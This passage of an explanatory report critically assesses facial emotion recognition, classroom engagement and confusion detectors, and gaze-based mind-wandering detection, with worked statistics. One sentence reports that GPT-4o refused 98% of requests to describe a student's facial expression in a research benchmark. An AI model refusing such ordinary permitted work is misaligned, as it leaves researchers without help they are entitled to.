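A second network labelled the situations in three million videos uploaded from mobile phones. It used the title, description and pictures to assign 653 contexts, such as a wedding, a sporting event or fireworks. The faces might have influenced this network, for example by leading it to label a video a practical joke because people in it were laughing. The team therefore repeated the analysis on another three million videos, with a network that used only the text to assign 1,953 contexts. The results were similar but slightly weaker.

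The researchers then calculated how strongly each of the 16 expressions was associated with each of the 653 contexts, which gave 10,448 values per region. Expressions labelled as amusement were more common in videos of practical jokes, awe in videos of fireworks, and triumph in videos of sport. According to Cosmos' *Do facial expressions transcend culture?*, doubt was associated with police, concentration with studying and martial arts, and pain with weightlifting but also with music.

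Finally, the team compared the regions' lists of numbers and found that about 70% of the pattern was shared. Each of the 16 expressions had distinct associations that held across regions. Neighbouring regions were generally more alike. India and the Middle East shared 85% of the variation in their patterns with each other, but only 64% with the United States and 54% with Canada.

Anwar's article for the University of California reports that people from different cultures share about 70% of the expressions they use in response to different situations. This figure is easy to misread because it compares regions' patterns of associations between expressions and situations, and those associations can be weak. The numbers below are invented.

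| Expression and context | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement, practical jokes | .10 | .05 |
| Awe, fireworks | .06 | .03 |
| Triumph, funerals | −.04 | −.02 |

The patterns in the two regions match perfectly because every number for B is half the number for A. But even the strongest link, .10, accounts for only 1% of the variation, so most people at the fireworks could have shown no awe.

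According to Cosmos, Barrett's commentary in the same issue praised the study's strengths but raised three problems with the labels. The annotators chose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl", so they were inferring a feeling. They also saw each face in its surroundings. Finally, they all came from one country, which matters in a study of universality.

The first objection limits what the labels mean but does not affect the associations. If the team had called the triumph expression "pattern 14", it would still have been more common in sports videos everywhere. The second objection is more serious. An annotator who sees an athlete cross a finishing line may choose "triumph" because of the race. The network would then learn to label faces at races as triumphant, perhaps from clues such as sweat, and would later find triumph at sporting events. The text-only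 analysis does not solve this, because it only stops faces from influencing the context labels, and contexts can still influence the expression labels.

Even so, one network detected similar patterns in 12 regions, which would be surprising if people in each place moved their faces in unrelated ways. The study cannot show whether people inherit these habits or learn them, because everyone in it lived in a society with internet access. Cowen noted this but pointed out that Western European expressions did not seem to dominate. The patterns in Indonesia and the Philippines were closest to the world average. Videos that people choose to upload are also an unusual sample of life, and Fridlund would expect people to make faces for the camera because it is an audience.

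The researchers did not ask anyone in the videos how they felt. Keltner told Anwar that the results support Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in the face is universal. Cowen was more careful, telling Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". The study supports a claim about which facial expressions go with which occasions, but a program that reads emotions from faces relies on a different claim, that expressions show what people feel.

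### Does the failure of six categories make faces uninformative?

Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Keltner published *Mapping the Passions* in 2019 alongside Barrett and colleagues' review. They argued that testing a six-emotion model does not show how informative faces are in general.

One reason is that a face may express something that is not on the list. According to Cowen's dissertation, among the six standard expressions, the awe face looks most like surprise, embarrassment most like happiness, and contempt most like disgust. Researchers who look only for the six would count an embarrassed smile as happiness, then record a mismatch because the person is not happy.

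People may also feel different things in the same situation. If a masked stranger frightens one baby and amuses another, their faces may differ because their emotions do. This is a good objection to studies that infer the emotion from the event, but a weaker one to studies in which people reported the emotion and still did not make the expected face.

The most ambitious part of the argument is about numbers. Cowen estimates that the six categories capture at most 30% of the variation in the feelings people reliably report and in the expressions people reliably recognise. Suppose feelings and faces matched perfectly, and the 70% that the categories miss on each side behaved like random error. The correction for measurement error used earlier would then give an observed correlation of

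1 × √(0.30 × 0.30) = 0.30

This happens to equal the average correlation that Durán and Fernández-Dols found. But the assumption about random error is extreme. If the six categories captured the same 30% of feelings and of faces, the correlation could still be perfect. The argument shows only that low correlations might hide a stronger relation.

Earlier results support both sides. Facial expressions matched amusement much more closely than other positive emotions, so finer categories would show a strong link that a single category of happiness hides. But finer categories don't help with surprise, because people usually didn't make the expected face even when surprise was clearly the right word for the situation.

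Cowen and his co-authors are therefore right that faces may be more informative than tests of the six categories suggest, but this does not validate any particular longer list. A company that sells a program with 28 labels has to show that each label matches what people feel, just as it would with six.

### Reporting only the movements

A program can also stop at the second step of the chain and report which action units occurred, how strong they were and how long they lasted. For the website reader, it might report a slight AU4 lasting three seconds. Developers can check this output against human FACS coders without deciding whether the reader is angry.

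Twenty action units, each present or absent, give 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations, so customers need some rule to interpret the output. A rule that turns AU4 (lowered brows) into "hostile" brings back the problem of inferring emotion from facial movement. Even if the developer accurately reports only the movement, a manager who receives "brows lowered for 60% of the meeting" may well supply the emotion label himself.

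Action units are most useful when researchers record them alongside people's reports of what they feel, then work out from the data which movements go with which feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes a study of this kind. Participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watched the 2,185 videos from Cowen and Keltner's study and reported what they felt. The researchers analysed 45,231 facial reactions, using both human and automated records of facial movement. They found 21 dimensions of emotion in the reports and could predict at least 12 of them from facial movements.

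This is better evidence that faces carry information about feelings than any study based on observers' labels. It also supports Cowen's view that six categories are too few. But the finding that faces predicted 12 dimensions doesn't show how accurately they did so for one person. The researchers report "massive individual differences" in experience. Many facial movements also differed in intensity between Japan and the other regions even when they went with similar feelings, so a program trained in one region could underestimate or overestimate feelings in another.

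### Adding voice, words and scene

The last approach gives the program the surrounding scene as well as the face. Barrett uses a photograph of a woman whose brows are furrowed, eyes shut tight and mouth wide open, apparently in terror. The full picture shows the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A program given only the face would probably label it fear or pain, while one that was also given the court might choose triumph. Triumph is a sensible label, but it is still an observer's inference about what she felt.

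Both sides accept that context matters, but they disagree about what it does. Cowen argues that context adjusts a signal that has its own meaning. He compares this to colour vision, in which two identical squares can look different against different backgrounds even though the eye has cells specialised for colour. He also notes that triumph depends on the body more than almost any other expression, so context may usually matter less than it does for Williams's face. Barrett argues that context helps to create the meaning, so a scowl means nothing in particular until it occurs with other signals. If she is right, developers cannot assign a meaning to each facial expression and then correct for context.

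The earlier scowl example shows how much context can contribute. With the rates used there, seeing a scowl multiplies the odds of anger by 3.5. Moving from a setting where people are angry 1% of the time to one where they are angry 50% of the time multiplies those odds by 99. A program that recognises the setting can therefore do well while barely using the face.

Programs that combine sources match their training labels better than those that use only one. In 2015 Sidney D'Mello and Jacqueline Kory pooled the results of 90 systems that used two or more sources, most often face and voice. On average, these were about 10% more accurate than their best single-source versions. The gain was 12.7% for systems trained on acted emotions but only 4.6% for those trained on natural ones. Vision-language models can use even more information, including the whole scene and any words that come with it.

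Higher accuracy on such labels does not show that context improves predictions of what people say they feel. Annotators who can see a wedding will expect joy, and a program trained on their labels will learn to predict joy at weddings. Both may be wrong about a guest who is unhappy about the marriage. Few studies have tested whether adding context predicts self-reports better than the face alone. It probably does, because situations affect feelings, but the size of the gain is unknown.

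A fair test would compare three programs against people's own reports of their feelings: one that uses only the face, one that uses only the context, and one that uses both. Suppose 80% of wedding guests report feeling happy. A context-only program that answers "happy" for every guest is right 80% of the time. If the combined program is right 82% of the time, the faces added two percentage points. The context is largely the same for everyone in a room, so a teacher or manager who wants to know who feels differently from the rest would have to rely on what each person's face, voice or words add.

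## Detecting confusion, boredom and concentration from the face

Teachers would like to know which pupils are confused, bored or concentrating, but seldom need to know which are disgusted or afraid. Researchers have spent about 20 years building programs to detect confusion, boredom and concentration from webcam video. Most of these researchers have given up the six-emotion model, but their programs still depend on somebody deciding what the learner felt.

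### Why learning researchers left the six categories

Much of this research began at the University of Memphis with AutoTutor, a program that teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. In an early study, seven college students said aloud what they were feeling while AutoTutor taught them, choosing from a list that included learning states, such as confusion and boredom, and some of the six categories, such as anger and disgust. *Facial Features for Affective State Detection in Learning Environments* (McDaniel, D'Mello and colleagues, 2007) reports that 91% of the students' 215 remarks were about boredom, confusion, curiosity, frustration or "eureka" moments.

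Seven students with a prepared list are weak evidence, but larger studies have had similar results. *Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) describes a meta-analysis of 24 studies that followed 1,740 learners in five countries for more than 1,000 hours. Confusion was less common than engagement, about as common as boredom and happiness, and far more common than disgust, fear, sadness or surprise. Of the six categories, only happiness seems to matter much in these lessons.

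According to D'Mello and Graesser, confusion arises when new information clashes with what a person already believes, so researchers can cause it on purpose. In one series of experiments, learners discussed a scientific study with two animated characters and reported more confusion when the characters contradicted each other than when they agreed. Being able to cause confusion this way makes it easier to study than anger, because researchers can check the person's own report against the event.

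Confusion is also not always bad for learning. People who partly resolved their confusion about how a device had broken down did better on a later test than people who stayed confused. If a program reported only that a student was confused, the teacher would not know whether to step in.

### Asking learners, peers and trained judges

For their main study, the Memphis team filmed the faces and screens of 28 undergraduates as each used AutoTutor for 32 minutes. Four people then judged each recording. The learner did so immediately afterwards, and another participant, the peer, did so a week later. The other two were judges the team had trained in FACS and dialogue features. All four chose from boredom, confusion, delight, frustration, surprise, neutral and "flow", meaning absorbed engagement.

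The recording paused every 20 seconds for a judgement, and the viewers could also stop it whenever they noticed something. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that two people agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

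| Pair | Judgements every 20 seconds | Moments the viewers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Learner and peer | .06 | .12 |
| Learner and trained judge 1 | .11 | .31 |
| Learner and trained judge 2 | .13 | .24 |
| Peer and trained judge 1 | .11 | .36 |
| Peer and trained judge 2 | .15 | .37 |
| The two trained judges | .31 | .71 |

The judges agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the learner. Their shared training may have helped them see what the learner forgot or would not admit, or it may have taught them the same conventions. These numbers cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The .71 also overstates their agreement, because it covers only moments that viewers found striking enough to stop for. When the two judges had to rate all 1,133 chosen moments, they agreed on 64% of them, a kappa of .49.

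At the regular 20-second pauses, the most common judgement was neutral (37%), followed by confusion (21%), flow (19%) and boredom (17%).

### What the face does in each state

McDaniel and colleagues took 212 of the moments on which the trained judges had agreed, to find out which facial movements went with which state. Two other people, who did not know the judgements, used FACS to code the three or four seconds of video before each moment. The table shows the correlations that were statistically significant for both coders.

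| State | Movements seen more often | Movements seen less often |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Lowered brows (.46 and .42), tightened eyelids (.16 and .28) | Lip corners pulled up (−.21 and −.15) |
| Delight | Lip corners pulled up (.52 and .46), dropped jaw (.36 and .28), parted lips (.34 and .34), tightened eyelids (.24 and .18) | Blinks (−.17 and −.18) |
| Frustration | Lip corners pulled up (.17 and .16) | None |
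| Boredom | None | Tightened eyelids (−.25 and −.22), lip corners pulled up (−.26 and −.30) |

Lowered brows account for about a fifth of the variation in whether the judges saw confusion, which is a lot for a single facial movement but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Bored faces looked like neutral ones, and both lacked these movements. The weak smile in frustration fits the earlier finding that 90% of people smiled when an online form kept going wrong.

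The team then used the movements to predict the judges' label for each clip. The predictions matched the labels 49% of the time, compared with 21% expected by chance. Kappa was .65 for delight and .41 for confusion, but only .12 for boredom and slightly below zero for frustration.

The judges could see the learner's face and had studied FACS, so the correlation for confusion may partly measure their own beliefs about lowered brows. The earlier study of seven students is a useful check because the students named their own states as they felt them, and lowered brows and tightened eyelids accompanied confusion there too. Other results did not replicate. Pulled-up lip corners had a weak positive association with confusion in the earlier study but a negative one in the later study, and the raised brows and dimpled cheeks that accompanied frustration in the earlier study did not do so in the later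 one.

Boredom has been hard to detect in other studies too. In 2014 Nigel Bosch, Sidney D'Mello and a colleague tried to recognise the emotional states of novice programmers from their faces. Their program did 22% better than chance on confusion and 23% better on frustration, but only 4% better on boredom.

The team left concentration out of the table because flow rarely appeared among the moments that viewers chose. The study therefore shows that lowered brows help to separate confusion from delight, boredom and a neutral face, but it does not test whether they separate confusion from concentration. Darwin thought they did, writing that a man's brow stays smooth in deep thought until he meets an obstacle. But people also lower their brows to focus on something close by, so a program that labels every lowered brow as confusion may mislabel people who are reading carefully.

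### What counts as engagement

Many developers try to detect "engagement" instead, but the term has several meanings. Education researchers often divide it into behavioural engagement (doing the work), emotional engagement (caring about it) and cognitive engagement (thinking hard). A pupil who completes every exercise but hates the subject has high behavioural engagement and low emotional engagement. *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement* (2022) reviewed 30 datasets for online learning and found that they defined and labelled engagement inconsistently, and that their definitions mostly did not match the one used in educational psychology.

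In *The Faces of Engagement* (2014), the most thorough early study, Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues explicitly set out to measure perceived engagement, meaning how engaged a student looks to someone else. They argued that automating this judgement would be useful because teachers already adapt to how engaged their students look. They filmed 34 undergraduates playing demanding memory and reasoning games on an iPad, and told labellers to rate how engaged each student appeared without guessing what was going on in the student's mind, so a picture taken mid-blink got the lowest rating.

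Labellers agreed best on clips of about ten seconds, where kappa was .68. For one-minute clips, kappa was only .39, partly because a student could drift off and come back within the same clip. Whitehill's team used a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The labellers could almost always tell the most engaged pictures from the least engaged (.96), but were less consistent about the four levels of engagement (.56).

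Whitehill and colleagues trained programs to recognise each level and tested them on students who were not in the training data. They scored the programs with a measure equivalent to AUC, the probability that a program gives a higher score to a random picture that belongs to the level than to one that does not. Guessing gives .50. The best program averaged .73 over the four levels, and a single human labeller averaged .70. But when the program rated pictures on the whole scale, its ratings correlated .50 with the average human rating, compared with .71 for a human labeller. It also gave the highest rating to 10% of the pictures that people had rated lowest, a mistake that human labellers made 1% of the time.

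A tilted head, closed eyes and raised inner brows all counted against the highest level of engagement. Brow raises increase Affectiva's commercial "engagement" score, however. Because the two measures define engagement differently, the same face could raise one score and lower the other.

### Engaged faces and test scores

The students in Whitehill's study took a three-minute test before and after the training, so the team could check whether looking engaged was related to performance. Among the 21 students analysed, the later test score correlated .47 with the share of time a student looked highly engaged to human labellers, and .44 with the first test score. Newswise's press release, *Computer Software Accurately Predicts Student Test Performance*, reported that engagement predicted later scores better than earlier scores did. But the difference between .47 and .44 was not statistically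 significant, and the .47 came from people's ratings. The software's ratings correlated .27 with the later score, which could easily be chance with so few students.

Students who did well on the first test also looked more engaged during training. A school that already has the first score needs to know what the face adds to it, and a partial correlation estimates this:

r(face, later test, holding first test fixed) = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

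Here a is the correlation between the face and the later test, b is the one between the face and the first test, and c is the one between the two tests. With the human ratings, a = .47, b = .57 and c = .44, and the result is about .29, which was not statistically significant. With the software's ratings, a = .27 and b = .64, and the result is

(.27 − .64 × .44) / √((1 − .64²) × (1 − .44²)) ≈ −.02

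In this small sample, the software's reading of the face added no predictive power to the first test score. Engagement ratings, whether from people or software, also didn't predict how much students improved. Whitehill and colleagues suggest this was because high scorers had little room to improve and nearly everyone was engaged in a short laboratory session. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that the face predicts learning.

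### Thirty pupils in a computer lab

Confusion, boredom and concentration are harder to detect in a classroom than in a laboratory. Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues put cheap webcams on the computers of a school in the southeastern United States while 137 pupils aged about 13 to 15 played a physics game. Trained observers walked around the room, glancing sideways at each pupil and judging their state from their face, speech, posture, gestures and progress in the game. A commercial program measured 19 action units, and the team trained detectors on two thirds of the pupils and tested them on the rest.

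| State | Share of the observers' judgements | AUC of the face detector |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 77.6% | .68 |
| Frustration | 13.5% | .63 |
| Boredom | 4.3% | .61 |
| Confusion | 2.3% | .65 |
| Delight | 2.3% | .87 |

Every detector beat guessing, but only delight, which people usually show with a smile, was easy to detect. The confusion detector was right 74% of the time, but a program that never reported confusion would have been right 97.7% of the time.

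The software could not find a usable face in about a third of cases, because pupils leaned on their hands, turned to friends or sat in bad light. The team therefore built a second set of detectors from the game's records, such as how long a pupil took on a level. These worked in 94% of cases but were less accurate than the face detectors. Combining the two sets worked in 98% of cases and was almost as accurate as using the face alone.

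So the face added something to the log data. The comparison somewhat favours the face, because both kinds of detector had to match the judgements of observers who had looked at the pupils' faces. Logs can also be very informative when the program is a tutor that asks questions. With AutoTutor, confusion tended to come early in the session, after vague hints or negative feedback, and with slow, short answers. McDaniel and colleagues had some success separating boredom from a neutral state using the dialogue record, which they could not do from the face.

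Learners almost never tell a tutoring program that they are confused. D'Mello and Graesser found only one "I'm confused" in 1,167 student responses to AutoTutor. A button marked "I'm lost" might therefore get little use, but it would record the learner's own view.

### DAiSEE and its labels

Most recent programs learn from DAiSEE, a public dataset that Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) built from webcam recordings of 112 students. Each student watched one educational and one recreational video, about 20 minutes in all. The team cut the recordings into 9,068 usable ten-second clips. They paid online workers to rate each clip for engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration on a four-point scale from very low to very high, but did not ask the students how they felt.

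Ten workers rated each clip, and two teams of three psychologists rated a sample of 1,157 clips. Gupta and colleagues discarded workers whose agreement with the psychologists (kappa) was below .50, which left a typical clip with four ratings. An algorithm then estimated the most likely label for each clip. Even with those workers removed, the final labels matched the psychologists' on 70% of the sample.

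The labels are also very uneven. Only 61 clips are labelled as having very low engagement, and 87 as having very high frustration. The table compares the best program in the original paper with one that always gives the most common label in the whole dataset.

| State | Most common label | Accuracy from always giving it | Best program in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Very low | 43% | 54% |
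| Confusion | Very low | 66% | 72% |
| Engagement | High | 49% | 58% |
| Frustration | Very low | 77% | 79% |

Gupta and colleagues also merged the four engagement levels into "engaged" and "not engaged", and reported an accuracy of 94.6%. In DAiSEE, 94.3% of clips are in the "engaged" group, so a program that labelled every clip "engaged" would have been about as accurate.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

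Larger networks have not solved this problem. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) cites work in which even an advanced model stayed below 60% accuracy on DAiSEE's engagement levels, and describes the labels as subjective and noisy. Li (2026), in *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy*, compared how many of the less common clips 11 programs found. Li counted a clip as confused if its confusion label was above "very low", which was true of a third of the dataset. The program with the best average accuracy found only 11% of the confused clips and 15% of the frustrated ones.

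In the same comparison, a simpler program that Li had adjusted to give more weight to rare labels flagged 62% of the clips with confusion. It also flagged 62% of the clips without confusion, so a flagged clip was no more likely to show confusion than an unflagged one.

Li's own small program did best on macro F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, but it averaged only .48 over the four states. It starts from a network trained on the web faces of FER2013 and discards that network's outputs for anger, fear and sadness because they were unreliable. A face posted online under "angry" is a poor guide to a student at a desk, but Huo and Ge also chose FER2013 for their teaching system, reasoning that students' expressions and the web pictures are both natural.

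Vision-language models can be applied to this task without training on classroom data. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, gave five of them a single frame from each of 300 DAiSEE clips. The highest kappa with the dataset's labels was .10. The best accuracy was 39%, against 35% for always giving the same answer, and rewording the question changed one model's accuracy from 5% to 39%. When asked to describe the student's expression first, GPT-4o refused 98% of the time. Newer models given the full video could do better, because all five were well behind the best available by 2026 and the human raters saw more than a single frame.

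The same models did much better on pictures of whole classrooms, where two of them reached a kappa of about .60. The "engagement" label for those pictures was an average of scores for visible behaviour, so nobody had to infer a pupil's state of mind. A raised hand scored 3, reading or writing 2, leaning over the table 1, and using a phone 0.

In *ConfusionBench*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent result on confusion. They point out that each ten-second DAiSEE clip has one confusion label, although the sign of confusion may last only a second or two, and that some clips labelled as confused show no visible sign of it. They cut the clips into two-second pieces and had two experts check the best candidates, which gave 224 confused pieces and 226 others. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, classified 80% of these pieces correctly and found 89% of the confused ones.

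The test was easier than it looks. Gemini had helped to choose the candidates, so every confused piece was one it had already labelled confused. For the confused group, the researchers then kept pieces with signs such as lowered brows and tightened eyelids. They filled the other group mostly with pieces that had none of these signs, so a program could score well just by labelling lowered brows as confusion. On ten unedited five-minute recordings, Gemini reported 201 episodes of confusion where the researchers had marked 101. Only 38% of Gemini's episodes overlapped a marked one by at least a tenth.

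A few newer datasets use better ground truth. *PriorNet* (2026) describes one called DREAMS, in which 32 people rated their own engagement every 40 seconds while watching videos. The group is small, but a program that predicted their ratings would measure something closer to their state. Adding gaze data does not necessarily help. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Models to Detect Attention in Educational Videos* (2026), Gemini 3 received videos marked with where learners were looking and struggled to beat simple statistical baselines.

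### Testing on people the program has never seen

A program can appear to detect engagement when it has only learned to recognise faces. The DAiSEE dataset has about 81 clips of each student, mostly from the same room and the same 20 minutes. Suppose 80% of each student's clips have the same engagement label. If a developer tests the program on a random fifth of the clips and trains it on the rest, nearly every student in the test will also be in the training data. A program that memorised each student's usual label would be about 80% accurate without detecting engagement, and would be useless in a new class.

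Goyal and colleagues found evidence of this risk in CLIP, one of their five models. It grouped the DAiSEE frames by student and appearance, with all the engagement levels mixed together in each group. The standard defence is to make sure that no one appears in both the training and test data. DAiSEE's official split does this, as do Whitehill's and Bosch's tests and EngageNet, a collection of 11,311 clips from 127 people.

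Even when a detector is tested on new people, they may resemble the people it was trained on if they come from the same school. Whitehill's team trained its detector on students at a historically Black university and then tested it on Asian-American and white students at a university in California. The correlation with human ratings fell from .50 to .36, and the AUC for telling the most engaged from the least engaged fell from .93 to .80. The performance of Bosch's detectors fell by less than 4% when the team trained and tested them on different days, or on pupils of different genders or ethnic groups. That is encouraging, but all the pupils were about the same age, in one place, playing the same game.

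### A class of thirty

If 3 pupils in a class of 30 are confused, a program that detects 80% of confused pupils and wrongly flags 15% of the others will flag, on average, about 2 confused pupils and 4 who are not confused.

- Confused pupils flagged: 3 × 0.80 = 2.4
- Other pupils flagged: 27 × 0.15 = 4.05
- Share of flags that are right: 2.4 / (2.4 + 4.05) = 37%

As in the Bayes' rule example with scowls, most of the flags are wrong, because pupils who are not confused outnumber those who are by nine to one. A teacher could still use the flags. Two or three of the six or seven flagged pupils are confused, compared with fewer than one, on average, if the teacher picked the same number at random. A wrong flag leads only to a short conversation, provided nobody records it as a fact about the pupil.

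This imaginary program is much better than the ones researchers have tested in schools. If its scores for confused pupils and for other pupils follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about .91. Bosch's confusion detector had an AUC of .65. On the same assumption, a detector with that AUC would have to flag 62% of the other pupils to find 80% of the confused ones. The table shows the share of flags that would be correct.

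| Detector | 10% of pupils confused | 2.3% confused, as in Bosch's classes |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 80%, wrongly flags 15% | 37% | 11% |
| Finds 80%, wrongly flags 62% | 13% | 3% |

Flagging pupils at random would be right 10% and 2.3% of the time, so the realistic detector does barely better than chance. It would also miss pupils whose faces the camera cannot read. If that is a third of the class, even the better program would find, on average, only 1.6 of the 3 confused pupils.

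Checking more often does not help much either. Even with the lower error rate, a program that judged the class once a minute for 40 minutes would raise about 160 false flags. If these were spread evenly, each pupil who was never confused would get about six, which a teacher could learn to ignore. But a pupil whose brows naturally sit low, or who frowns to see the board, could get 30 and would look like the most confused person in the room.

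## What the eyes say about attention

Most of the classroom programs in the previous section learned from people's judgements of how engaged a learner looked. Tracking a learner's eyes involves less guesswork, because gaze direction can be physically measured. But "attention" can mean where a person's eyes point, how alert they are or what they are thinking about, and one often doesn't reveal the others. A pupil can stare at a textbook, wide awake, while planning the weekend, or look at the ceiling while working out a sum.

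### Measuring the head, gaze and eyelids

Software estimates which way a head is facing from the same facial landmarks that expression software uses. It calculates how far a standard three-dimensional head would have to turn for those points to line up with the picture. This gives three angles, for turning left or right, nodding up or down, and tilting towards a shoulder. Head direction doesn't always show where someone is looking, because a person who turns their head 20° to the left and their eyes 20° back to the right is looking straight ahead.

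Laboratory eye trackers shine infrared light on the eyes and compare the position of the pupil with the light's reflection on the cornea. They take 500 to 2,000 pictures a second. Webcams have no infrared lamp and usually take 30 to 60 pictures a second, and the eyes fill only a small area of each picture. Webcam software therefore needs examples from each user, who looks at or clicks on dots at known places on the screen. It then fits a formula that uses the appearance of the eyes to estimate where on the screen the user is looking.

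Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested Chiasm, a webcam tracker made by their own company, on 505 people using their own computers. Just after this calibration, the average error was 2.39 cm. For someone sitting 60 cm from the screen, that is an angle of about 2.3°:

error on the screen = viewing distance × tan(angle) = 60 cm × tan(2.28°) ≈ 2.39 cm

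If lines of text are half a centimetre apart, the estimate is off by nearly five lines. The tracker can show which half of a page someone is looking at, but not which sentence they are reading.

The 2.3° is also the most favorable figure. On a second set of dots the average error was 3.18 cm, and it rose to 3.77 cm after a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads. Errors were larger for people who wore glasses. In a comparison with 101 people for each program, WebGazer, a free program that many researchers use, had an error of 4.51 cm, against 2.18 cm for Chiasm.

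*Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) reports a median error of 3.72° for WebGazer in a national sample, compared with 0.76° in the laboratory. The paper defines error as the distance between where one viewer looked on average and where everyone else looked on the same image, so part of the 3.72° may come from real differences between viewers.

Eyelid closure is simpler to measure. A common method is the eye aspect ratio:

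eye aspect ratio = average height of the eye opening / width of the eye

An eye 30 pixels wide with its lids 9 pixels apart has a height-to-width ratio of 0.30. If the lids droop to 3 pixels apart, the ratio falls to 0.10. People's eyes differ in shape, so software that uses a fixed threshold can mistake naturally narrow eyes for sleepy ones.

### Detecting a wandering mind

Even a perfect eye tracker would not show what a person is thinking about. Mind wandering is a shift of attention from a task to unrelated thoughts, and the eyes often stay on the task. *From the Lab to the Wild* (Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis which found that learners' minds wander for about 30% of the time they spend on educational activities. How often their minds wander explains about 7% of the variation in learning outcomes.

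No behaviour or brain signal identifies mind wandering with certainty, so researchers have to ask participants about it. In the self-caught method, participants press a key whenever they notice their mind has wandered, which misses every episode they don't notice. In the probe-caught method, the computer interrupts them from time to time with a question about what they were thinking, which can disturb the learning researchers want to study.

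Bosch and D'Mello used both methods in *Automatic Detection of Mind Wandering from Video* (2021). In the laboratory, people read from a screen and reported their own lapses. In a classroom, pupils using tutoring software answered probes, and a program extracted their facial movements live so nobody had to record the children. The detectors worked from ten-second stretches of video. On F1, the combined measure described earlier, they scored .478 in the laboratory and .414 in the classroom. Researchers in this field often correct F1 for chance, as kappa does for agreement. On that measure, the detectors improved on chance by 25% and 20%, which implies chance levels of about .30 and .27.

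These scores are less impressive than they look, because F1 can reward a program for flagging too much. If minds wander in 30% of clips, a program that flags every clip finds all the wandering and is right 30% of the time:

F1 = 2 × 0.30 × 1 / (0.30 + 1) = 0.46

That is almost the laboratory score. With a rate of 27%, flagging every clip as wandering gives about .42, slightly more than the classroom score. One of the detectors that Bühler and colleagues tested did almost exactly this. It found 99% of the wandering clips, 30% of the clips it flagged were wandering, and it scored .461.

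AUC, the ranking measure from the previous section, is fairer because flagging every clip does not raise it. *Can Computers Outperform Humans in Detecting User Zone-Outs?* (Bosch and D'Mello, 2022) reported an AUC of .598 for a program that judged readers' faces in the ten seconds before they reported a lapse. The pooled judgements of nine untrained observers reached .589, and combining them with the program gave .644. These scores are not far above the .50 that guessing gives, so there may be little to see on a reader's face, as with the people who noticed a robot's mistakes without showing it.

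*Real-time estimation of overt attention from dynamic features of the face* measured attention by how closely each student's eye movements matched those of others watching the same video, rather than by asking students what they were thinking. From face video alone, a program could predict 26% to 30% of the variation in this measure for people it had not seen before. But a student can follow the speaker's pointer like everyone else while thinking about something unrelated.

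### From the laboratory to the classroom and home

The fall from .478 to .414 in Bosch and D'Mello's study is modest, and some of it may come from the change in how participants reported their lapses. The fall is larger for dedicated eye trackers when a system has to work live. In *Automated gaze-based mind wandering detection during computerized learning in classrooms*, Hutt, Krasich and colleagues put inexpensive trackers in front of high-school students learning biology. F1 was .59 when the team analysed recordings afterwards but .40 when the detector ran during the lesson, against .24 by chance. According to Bühler and colleagues, gaze-based detectors in the same classroom setting still scored higher (.45 to .49) than detectors based on facial movements (about .31).

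Bühler's team also trained detectors on American students reading in a laboratory and tested them on 15 Korean students watching a lecture at home. The detector with the best F1 score found 83% of the mind wandering, but only 22% of its flags were right. Flagging at random would have been right 17% of the time.

The team got better results by estimating how much each person's mind wandered overall. Across the 15 students, these estimates had a correlation of .48 with the students' own reports, which was not statistically significant. The correlation rose to .80 after the researchers lowered the threshold for flagging mind wandering, but they adjusted that threshold using the same 15 students, so the result needs a test on new people. If it holds up, detectors could help lecturers find dull stretches of a video, even though they cannot judge whether one student is paying attention at a given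 moment.

Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings*, ran 13 kinds of program on 14 datasets, always testing on people who were not in the training data. The table shows the detector with the best F1 for each of seven datasets.

| Data | Task | Clips with mind wandering | Flags that were right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face video, Colorado | Reading in a laboratory | 37% | 44% | .60 |
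| Face video, Korea | Lecture at home | 24% | 35% | .56 |
| Face video, Germany | Lecture in a laboratory | 40% | 52% | .33 |
| Laboratory eye tracker | Teaching videos | 47% | 61% | .68 |
| Webcam gaze, New Hampshire | Story at home | 31% | 37% | .62 |
| Webcam gaze, USA | Reading at home | 38% | 37% | .51 |
| Webcam gaze, online sample | Teaching video at home | 41% | 41% | .48 |

Two of the three webcam gaze detectors did no better than guessing, which is unsurprising given webcam trackers' errors. The German AUC of .33 is worse than guessing and conflicts with that detector's other scores, so one of the figures is probably unreliable. The Korean data came from only ten people, which leaves one or two people to test the detector on.

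Bodonhelyi's team also tried to detect mind wandering from the seconds after a learner reported it, and the AUC for the German videos rose to .79. Only the wandering clips in that test came from just after a question, so the program may have learned what people look like when they have just answered one.

Weak detectors can still be useful if a false alarm does little harm. In several experiments, feedback or questions triggered by an eye tracker reduced mind wandering or its effect on reading comprehension. Bühler and colleagues suggest gentle responses, such as an end-of-lesson prompt to reread a passage.

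### What teachers and observers can see

In *Attentive or Not?*, Goldberg, Sümer and colleagues (2019) tested how much trained observers can learn about attention from students' visible behaviour. They filmed 52 university students in three seminars taught by the same person. Three raters per seminar used a joystick to score each student every second, from −2 for disrupting others to +2 for asking questions or explaining the material. Agreement between raters was .65 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

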